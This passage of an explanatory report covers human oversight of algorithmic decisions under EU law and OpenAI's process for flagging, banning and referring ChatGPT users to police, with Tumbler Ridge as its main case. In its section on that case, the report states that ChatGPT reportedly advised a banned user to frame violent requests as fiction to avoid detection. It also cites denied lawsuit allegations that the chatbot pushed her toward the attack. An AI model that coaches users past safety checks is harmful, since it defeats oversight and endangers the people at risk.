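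The law applies only to denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. This makes sense if wrongly denying a patient treatment does more harm than wrongly paying a claim.

### What European law requires

The word "solely" creates a similar problem in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green points out that a literal reading of this rule excludes decisions with almost any human involvement. An organisation could therefore avoid the rule by having someone approve every output without checking it.

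In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off on a decision. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. So even when a bank employee signs the decision, the score's actual influence on it also matters.

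*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) summarises the main requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The people who oversee a system should be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They should also be able to decide not to use the output, or to override it. Article 14 has been postponed along with the Act's rules on logs, and will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

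An auditor could turn these demands into a checklist, but *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* warns that checklists may do little to reduce the risks the Act is meant to address. The auditor could confirm that the screen has an override button and that staff attended a course on automation bias, yet staff with 30 seconds per case could still approve nearly everything. The auditor would learn more from a test with known wrong scores, like the one suggested earlier for setting review speeds, especially if it also counted the correct scores that staff rejected.

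### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks rules like these can do harm even when organisations obey them. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input, though none of these defines the term precisely.

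He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that promising oversight makes a poor algorithm look safe enough to use, and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the officials who bought it to the staff who work with it.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required judges to keep their discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. If it must not change any, judges have no reason to use it.

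In another case, police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but Green argues that the leaders who chose the system were mostly responsible.

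Green proposes that an agency publish a written case for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after a public review had approved it. Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

The strongest reply to the first step of Green's argument is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception, and the later Colorado trial found signs that teams with a score chose better than the algorithm would have alone. He also accepts that better design and training could improve oversight, but doubts they could solve the problem. He argues that organisations adopt algorithms because algorithms predict better than people, so checking a prediction is harder than making one.

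Green's objection holds for a reviewer who has to make the whole prediction again. A call worker has a much easier task when a family's file contradicts the score, because she only has to notice the contradiction. The objection is therefore weaker where staff have information that the algorithm lacks than where they see only what it has already processed.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* takes a position between Green and the policies he criticises. It defends human oversight as a way to reduce risk, but urges caution about writing it into law without a clear account of what makes it effective, and suggests that Article 14 could benefit from more precise conditions. Green's public reviewers could then demand specific evidence, such as the number of minutes per case or the results of a test with wrong scores.

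Approval before launch would still miss faults that appear later. Allegheny County's database queries failed while the tool was in use, so a review of the original model could have found nothing wrong. Call workers overrode many of the resulting scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed its inputs. The researchers also warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records that had allowed them to correct the scores.

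## How do AI companies handle the accounts their classifiers flag?

AI companies also use classifiers to look for dangerous behaviour among their users. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that someone is breaking its rules or planning violence. Staff review flagged accounts and can ban the user or, in a small share of cases, tell the police. In 2025 OpenAI banned one flagged user but did not report her, and eight months later she killed eight people.

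### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. The automated tools that search for possible violations include classifiers, language models that reason about what a user has written, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Users and outside organisations can also report an account, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

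Trained staff then read the flagged activity and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They need this context because a question about a past shooting could come from a student, a novelist or someone planning an attack. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules or refer the case for closer review.

If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. For lesser violations, it can send a warning or limit access.

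When a case suggests serious harm outside the chat, staff investigate it in more detail and assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to other people. For most bans, including most bans for violence, it contacts only the user.

A banned user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI restores access if the appeal succeeds. In its April post, OpenAI promises to review appeals, but its moderation page, updated in May, says only that the company "may" reassess a decision. Appeals can correct wrongful bans but not cases where OpenAI missed a danger, because the people at risk do not know there was a decision to contest.

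Neither page gives the number of flags, the number of reviewers or the time reviewers spend on each case, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's reviewers face the kind of overload seen in Facebook's review queues.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones magazine's *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account without reporting it.

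On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people: two family members at home, and five children and an educator at a secondary school. She then killed herself.

Later that month, The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's earlier decision, relying partly on unnamed people at the company. Other claims come from a later Mother Jones investigation and from lawsuits, so some parts of the story have stronger evidence than others.

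| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged and banned the account but did not report it | The Wall Street Journal | Confirmed |
| Employees urged leaders to warn the police | The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources | Did not dispute it |
| Van Rootselaar had a second account | OpenAI's open letter to Canadian leaders | Disclosed by OpenAI, without details of its contents |
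| ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid another flag | Chat records and unnamed sources | Did not respond to questions |
| Leaders knew that she was planning a mass attack, and ChatGPT pushed her towards it | Allegations in lawsuits | Denied |

Futurism's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* reports the company's response to the unnamed sources. The material on the second account is from Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which cites chat records its reporter reviewed and three people with knowledge of the matter. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits. British Columbia's government is also suing, and the police investigation continues, according to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

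Detection and review both worked for the first account. The software flagged it, and employees read the conversations and saw a possible danger. A more accurate classifier would only have flagged the same account. The decision that mattered came after the review, and the employees who wanted to call the police did not have the authority.

The earlier formula for the share of harmful cases stopped therefore needs another factor here, the share of recognised cases in which the company acts strongly enough. In the invented organisation, 64% of harmful cases reach a reviewer who recognises them. Suppose stopping them requires a police referral, and managers approve one in only a quarter of those cases. The police then hear about 16% of harmful cases. If everything else stayed the same, a perfect classifier would raise that figure to 20%, and approving half of the referrals would raise it to 32%.

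Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar opened a second account soon after the ban and used it for eight months to discuss guns, explosives and earlier school shootings. If OpenAI's software missed these conversations, or did not notice that a banned user had returned, better detection might have given the company another chance to act. Someone reviewing the second account would not have seen the pattern of behaviour that worried employees in June unless OpenAI had connected the two accounts.

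Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, so a report might have made no difference. But that knowledge might also have made a report more useful, because police could have combined what they knew, some of which OpenAI did not, with conversations that only OpenAI had seen.

OpenAI has since announced a way to intervene before any ban. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. Mistakes at this stage do limited harm because a novelist whose chat ends can start another, so it makes sense to act faster here than on a ban or a police referral. However, a determined user can learn from each ended chat what to avoid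 writing next time. When Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about her ban, it reportedly advised her to present violent requests as fiction.

### When to tell the police

The decision on Van Rootselaar's account was part of a wider disagreement inside OpenAI. The Indian newspaper Mint summarises a Wall Street Journal report, again based on unnamed sources, about a meeting in the summer of 2025. Staff from several departments reviewed about ten cases to work out when the company should contact the police. Investigators wanted to contact them far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year then typical.

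The legal team argued that users deserved more privacy, a view chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed. OpenAI also pointed out that reporting too many people does harm. An unannounced police visit over something a teenager typed can distress the whole family, even when the teenager never meant to hurt anyone.

Two of the cases show how hard it is to decide which users to report. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, although he had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since then.

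That outcome does not prove the decision right. If there was a 5% risk that he would carry out an attack, reporting him could have been the better choice, even though most likely nothing would happen. Referrals are just as hard to judge afterwards, because when the police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan.

The rule for overrides in the previous section can be adapted to this decision. OpenAI should refer a user if

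p > H_n / (H_n + H_m),

where p is the probability that the user is planning an attack, H_n is the harm from a needless referral and H_m is the average harm that a justified referral would prevent. If H_m is 99 times as large as H_n, OpenAI should refer anyone whose risk is above 1%. Among users just above that line, about 99 of every 100 referrals would concern people who were not planning an attack. Investigators and lawyers could agree completely about a user's risk and still disagree about calling the police, because they give different weight to a needless visit.

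A low threshold would also move work from OpenAI's reviewers to the police, who have limited time as well. If officers received hundreds of weak reports, they might take longer to reach the serious ones or start to discount them all, as the Copenhagen dispatchers may have done with cardiac-arrest alerts.

In June 2025, even an accurate forecast of the Tumbler Ridge shooting might have failed the requirement that a threat be imminent, because the shooting was still eight months away. A threat can become imminent later, but a company that has banned the user may no longer be able to see the change.

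OpenAI now appears to apply its referral test less strictly. In its April post, the company calls the criteria flexible, because a user may pose an imminent and credible risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The test's wording has barely changed since 2025, so the main change seems to be that staff need less evidence to decide that a case meets it. Altman has apologised for the failure to alert the police, and Mint reports that OpenAI says it would refer Van Rootselaar's account today. Outsiders cannot check that claim, because the post does not list the structured criteria staff use to assess risk.

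### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Its earlier rate was 15 to 30 a year, or about four to eight a quarter, so the new figure is at least 25 times as high.

Looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, since user growth alone is unlikely to explain such a large one. Better detection and more conversations about violence could also have contributed. The two figures may also count different things, since the lower one comes from unnamed sources and the higher one from the company. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many users the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to arrests.

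OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt.

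The dates mean his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter started. The referral may well have protected a child, but it is not one of the 200 the company was describing.

The farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could help either side. They might show that the chatbot introduced a violent idea and the farmer merely went along with it, or that he kept returning to the subject after it refused to help. Without them, police have less context than OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to have.

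OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two violence referrals a day in the third quarter. This may be partly because software can match a known illegal image to a database, whereas someone has to judge whether a violent conversation is a plan or a story.

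The same page reports that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months, along with 146 other requests for the content of conversations or files and 620 for information such as account details. It links to OpenAI's reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but gives no figures for bans, appeals or reversals.

### Figures that would show whether the process works

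The number of referrals says very little about their quality. In the table, two invented companies each make 200 referrals in a quarter.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Average review time | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Referrals to police | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals that concerned a real plan | 100 | 10 |
| Users with a real plan whom the company did not refer | 300 | 5 |

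Company A reports 100 of the 400 users who have a real plan, or 25%, and half of its referrals are justified. Company B reports 10 of 15, or 67%, but 95% of its referrals send the police to someone who was not planning an attack. Company B's reviewers also have only a minute to tell a plan from a story. Both companies make 200 referrals, so publishing only that number would not show the difference between them.

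Flag counts and review times are the easiest of these figures to publish, because the company's software can record them automatically. Counting justified referrals would require information from the police, who may never say what they found. Even if they do, a visit that finds no weapon or written plan does not prove that the user was harmless.

A company could report how many banned users appeal and how many appeals succeed, but these figures can be misleading. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake. Only 10 of the 50 wrongly banned users appeal, and the company restores 8 of their accounts. Another 90 users appeal bans they deserved, and all 90 fail. The company could truthfully say that it reversed 8% of the bans users appealed, or 0.8% of all bans, even though 5% of its bans were wrong.

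A better way to measure mistaken bans would be to have reviewers recheck a random sample of bans without knowing the original decisions. User complaints cannot replace this check. Some people who say a company banned them for nothing are probably right, but outsiders usually cannot see the conversations, and complaints would not show how common such mistakes are.

Misses are the hardest to count. Auditing a sample of unflagged accounts works for the invented organisation because about 1% of its unflagged cases are harmful, but planned attacks are far rarer. If one account in a million belonged to someone planning an attack, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would have a 1% chance of including one. Staff would also have to read the private conversations of 10,000 people to check.

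A company could instead work backwards from known attacks. Whenever an attacker turned out to have used its chatbot, the company could publish where its process had stopped: no flag, a flag that a reviewer dismissed, a ban without a referral, or a referral that did not prevent the attack. Mother Jones reports, for example, that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had used ChatGPT extensively. A record of how OpenAI's system handled his account would show whether the Tumbler Ridge problem was typical. This method would still miss attackers whose chatbot use never came to light and people who made plans but gave them up.

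Outsiders can measure some misses without the company's records. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* mentions a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. The report found that parents often got a late alert, or none, after teenagers talked about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide with the teen version of ChatGPT. Testing referrals for violence in this way would need OpenAI's cooperation, because a convincing test could send the police to the researcher's home.

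OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will include anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically or a breakdown of referrals by country.
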